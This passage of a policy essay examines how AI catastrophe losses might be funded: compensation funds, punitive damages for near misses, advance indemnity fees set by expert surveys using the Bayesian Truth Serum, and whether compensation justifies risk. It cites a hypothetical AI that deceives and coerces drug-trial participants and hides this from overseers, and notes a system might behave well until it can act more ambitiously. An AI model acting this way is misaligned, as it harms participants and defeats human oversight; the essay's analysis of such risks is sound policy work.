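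Members would still subsidise careless outsiders, so the reserve should be small and other companies should contribute to it. A foreign developer that sells to American businesses could pay the same levy as an American one, and cloud companies could pay when they host a published model for customers. These charges would miss people who run published models on their own machines. Nobody has found a good way to charge them, and the harm they cause may be the hardest for any fund to cover.

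## Losses too large for any fund

A $20 billion fund would cover 4 per cent of a $500 billion loss. A rich government could borrow the other $480 billion and pay the victims. A worse disaster might leave that government unable to pay, or cripple the banks and markets that hold the fund's money, and the most severe would leave few or no survivors to make a claim.

The nuclear model compensates victims, deters operators from taking risks, and produces information about danger through premiums and inspections. These functions fail at different points as the loss grows.

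### Losses a government could still pay

Japan showed after Fukushima that a government can finance compensation far beyond a company's own resources. Victims of a $500 billion AI disaster in a rich country could also receive full compensation, but unless the government had promised it in advance, payment would depend on a political decision.

Deterrence weakens once the harm exceeds what the developer and its insurers can pay. Industry-funded schemes like the one Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes, in which rival developers cover the excess, raise this limit but don't remove it. Gabriel Weil estimates in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that joint liability would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

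Money also can't compensate the dead. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, support paying for lost income and medical bills, but argue that policy on deaths should focus on preventing them. They value preventing one expected death at about $9 million. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would be a $9 trillion loss, 450 times the $20 billion fund.

### Losses that cripple the state or leave no survivors

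A fund's assets are normally claims on others, such as government bonds, bank deposits or rights to developers' future revenue. If an AI-enabled attack shut down the payment system for months, even a full fund might be unable to pay anyone. The government could print money to cover the claims, but if prices then doubled, a family awarded $100,000 could buy only what $50,000 bought before. A small country would reach this point much sooner than the United States. Holding some reserves abroad would help, though not if markets failed everywhere. The courts might also have stopped working, so the threat of being sued over such a disaster would give developers little reason to be careful.

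If nobody survives, nobody can sue or be compensated. A developer's staff would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but perhaps not enough. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. If each of the roughly 8 billion people now alive is valued at $9 million, the expected loss is $72 billion, even before counting future generations. The company could still find the gamble very attractive, even though it is bad for the world.

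| Size of loss | Compensation | Deterrence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the fund but within the government's means | Possible, if the government pays | Stops growing once the developer and its insurers can pay no more | Inspections before the disaster, investigations after it |
| Cripples the state or the financial system | Partial and late at best | Comes mainly from costs the developer bears before the disaster | Inspections before the disaster, perhaps nothing after it |
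| Few or no survivors | None | Comes only from earlier costs and the fear of dying | Inspections before the disaster |

Ordinary insurance can't fill these gaps. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one of six conditions for an insurable risk, and Weil says current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Any payment meant to discourage larger disasters therefore has to be made before they happen. Weil would collect it after smaller accidents, while Trout would charge a regular fee.

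### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation isn't feasible. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts should make the developer pay for it through punitive damages, added to the compensation for the victims' own losses.

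*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

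The reasoning is that the companies responsible were lucky. They presumably thought the system was safe, and couldn't have known that its faults would show up in a drug trial rather than in something much worse.

Weil's follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

Punitive damages = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

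N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, Cₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and Cₜ is the total loss the developer could expect to compensate. Eₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, Eₚ is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries. Victims of deception would therefore receive more than victims of an ordinary software bug, and a developer would gain less from fixing bugs alone.

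The $2 billion award is large enough only if the drug-trial accident was certain to happen and reach court. If the chance of both was 10 per cent, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this, because the expected value of Cₜ would then be $1 million, raising the total award to $20 billion. But the post also suggests using the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $2 billion. To deter developers properly, courts would have to award $20 billion, twice the largest insurance policy Weil thinks is available.

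Estimating N is the hardest part. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so. Each side would then call experts, and the jury would choose an estimate. Unlike a regulator setting a fee before release, the jury would at least know how the system had failed.

### Could a court make such an award?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that followed normal safety practice could easily avoid them. State legislatures could remove this requirement. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

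The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), reproduced by Justia, a smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside by five votes to four because the jury might have been punishing the company for harming other smokers. The majority reasoned that a defendant can't properly answer claims from people who aren't in court. Jurors may consider danger to the public when they judge how bad the conduct was, but they can't punish the defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

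Almost all of Weil's $2 billion is for risk to people other than the plaintiff. The US Supreme Court has let punitive damages reflect harm that could have happened but didn't, and in 1993 it upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss. But in the Philip Morris case, it said the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff. A drug-trial participant could argue that an extinction risk threatened them too, but a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life valued at $9 million is worth only $9.

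The size of the award is also a problem. The Court has said that punitive damages are more likely to be constitutional if they are less than ten times the compensation, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's concern about fair warning, because developers would know the rule before releasing a model. They could also contest the catastrophic risk at trial with their own experts. These arguments are reasonable, but the Court would probably still have to narrow its ruling on strangers. Weil doesn't expect judges to make the necessary changes on their own and prefers legislation.

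### Will there be warning cases?

Punitive damages also depend on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents before they cause a catastrophe. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there were 1,000 of these accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a loss 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten accidents, they could cover a loss ten times that amount. If the largest policy pays $10 billion, the limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion.

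In the drug-trial example, a warning case has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and a catastrophe has a 0.2 per cent chance, so a warning case is 50 times as likely. The limit would be $500 billion, half the loss in the example.

Some dangerous systems might give no warning, because a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to do something much more ambitious. Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts both weaknesses and, because of the second, wants the formula to give heavy weight to the connection between the injury and the larger risk.

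The plan can work even if developers lose few cases, as long as they expect to lose. But a developer that thinks warnings are unlikely, or doesn't believe in catastrophic risk, won't expect to pay. Weil would therefore also require liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious insurer has to approve the risk. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil was still presenting both measures.

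### Charging a fee in advance

Trout's alternative, which doesn't need a warning case, is for the government to indemnify AI developers against uninsurable losses. Participation would be compulsory, and each developer would pay a fee based on its risk. In the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, the fee would be $480 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the developer $240 million a year, whether or not an accident happened.

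Weil objects to taxes of this kind because nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model is when it is released. Trout would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers, who may know things regulators don't. Developers could also learn from the survey which risks they have to reduce to lower their fees.

It is difficult to give people a reason to answer carefully and honestly. A bet on next month's weather can reward an accurate forecaster, but winnings from a bet on the end of civilisation would be worthless. Trout therefore proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. It compares people's answers with one another, so the organiser can pay them immediately.

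Each expert would answer two questions. What is the risk, chosen from a list of ranges? And what share of the other experts will choose each range? An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the respondents choose when the average prediction was a quarter. Experts also score better if their predictions are accurate. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, combine the two parts like this:

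Score = log(x / y) + Σ xₖ log(pₖ / xₖ)

Here x is the share of people who chose the expert's answer, and y is the group's average prediction for it (a geometric mean). In the second part, pₖ is the expert's own prediction for answer k, and xₖ is the actual share. With natural logarithms, the surprisingly common answer in the example earns 0.69 points. If the group had predicted 75 per cent instead of 25, the same answer would lose 0.41 points. Perfect predictions lose no points, and any error reduces the score.

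This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who considers a model dangerous will expect more colleagues to agree than the group predicts. To that expert, "dangerous" therefore looks like the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicts, so the expert does best by choosing it.

### How the survey could fail

Frank and colleagues asked people online to flip coins and report the results, paying them a cent for each head reported. Tails made up 43 per cent of reported flips without the scoring method and 47 per cent with it, closer to the 50 per cent that honest reports should produce. But the researchers told participants that an algorithm would measure their honesty without explaining how it worked. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls this the "intimidation method".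 It seems less likely to work on AI companies, which can hire economists to study the scoring method.

The companies would also care how the government used their answers, whereas Lehmann explains that methods of this kind assume respondents don't. Suppose all 50 experts on a panel believe that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and the government bases the fee on their average answer. A developer's employee who answers zero would cut the $480 million fee by $9.6 million, which is probably far more than the survey could pay for honesty. The government could ignore employees' answers when setting their own employer's fee, but those employees might then exaggerate the risk from a rival.

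Respondents can also collude on a false answer and score at least as well as if they had been honest. Lehmann describes a test of a similar method in which players quickly learned to collude, while a group with fixed pay gave more truthful answers. Collusion may be easier among frontier developers because there are few of them and many of their researchers know one another.

A small panel also weakens the theoretical guarantee of honesty. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), the original method guarantees that honesty is a stable strategy only with infinitely many respondents. Later versions work with two or three, but are usually more complicated. The original method also needs fixed answer choices. If the experts chose "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", the fee could range from $48 million to $480 million.

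If every expert has overlooked the same kind of failure, they can all honestly report a low risk and score well for predicting one another's answers, and the fee would then be far too low. The theory also assumes that everyone starts from similar beliefs, which describes experts on AI risk poorly.

Lehmann concludes that organisations shouldn't rely on these methods yet, because the evidence is weak and people find most of them hard to understand. A simpler method rewards a group when its median estimate comes close to another group's. In a test with 1,284 people, those rewarded for matching skilled forecasters were about as accurate as those scored against the truth. This makes the simpler method a better candidate for a trial, but it has the same weakness as the others when everyone is wrong.

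### Does a compensation fund make the risk acceptable?

Supporters of a fund could argue for letting a company impose a dangerous technology on the public as follows:

1. A company may expose people to a risk if it makes good any harm that results.
2. Money can make good the harm.
3. The fund will have enough money when the harm happens.
4. The injured people, or their families, will be able to receive it.
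5. A company with such a fund may therefore impose the risk.

For damaged property after a moderate accident, the second, third and fourth premises are all plausible. The second is false if someone dies, even in a small accident, because paying the family doesn't restore the person. So the argument was never complete for nuclear power either. The third is false if the loss is $500 billion and the fund has $20 billion, although a government guarantee can cover the shortfall. That guarantee fails if the disaster cripples the government, and extinction would make the fourth premise false however much the fund contains.

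The risk of such a disaster may be worth accepting if its probability is tiny and the benefits of AI are enormous, but that argument has nothing to do with compensation. The company would have to defend its claims about the probability and the benefits without pointing to the fund.

The best argument for charging developers doesn't depend on whether victims can be compensated. A fee makes a dangerous model less profitable before anyone is hurt, and the money can help prevent the disaster. Trout and colleagues suggest that in return for a government backstop, developers could pay premiums that fund programmes for managing disruption caused by AI. They also say that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest net profit, though this is unsurprising because there has never been a large claim on the guarantee.

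Trout's indemnity plan would help fund safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add money. In the standard version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several companies want, but a developer could cheat by giving four friendly companies $1 million each to contribute on its behalf.

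Money spent on research is no longer available to victims. If the government promised to pay up to $480 billion and spent every fee on prevention, taxpayers would have to fund the entire payout after a disaster. Legislators therefore have to decide how much to save for victims and how much to spend on prevention when the state can cover the losses, but any money still in the fund would be wasted if a disaster left no survivors.

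A fee also lets a company take any risk it can afford. If the estimate behind the fee is ten times too low, the company may go ahead with a model that the correct fee would have stopped, and an extinction would leave no chance to correct the error. Weil suggests considering a system like drug approval if warning cases turn out to be unlikely. A regulator could then block a model's release, however much its developer was willing to pay.
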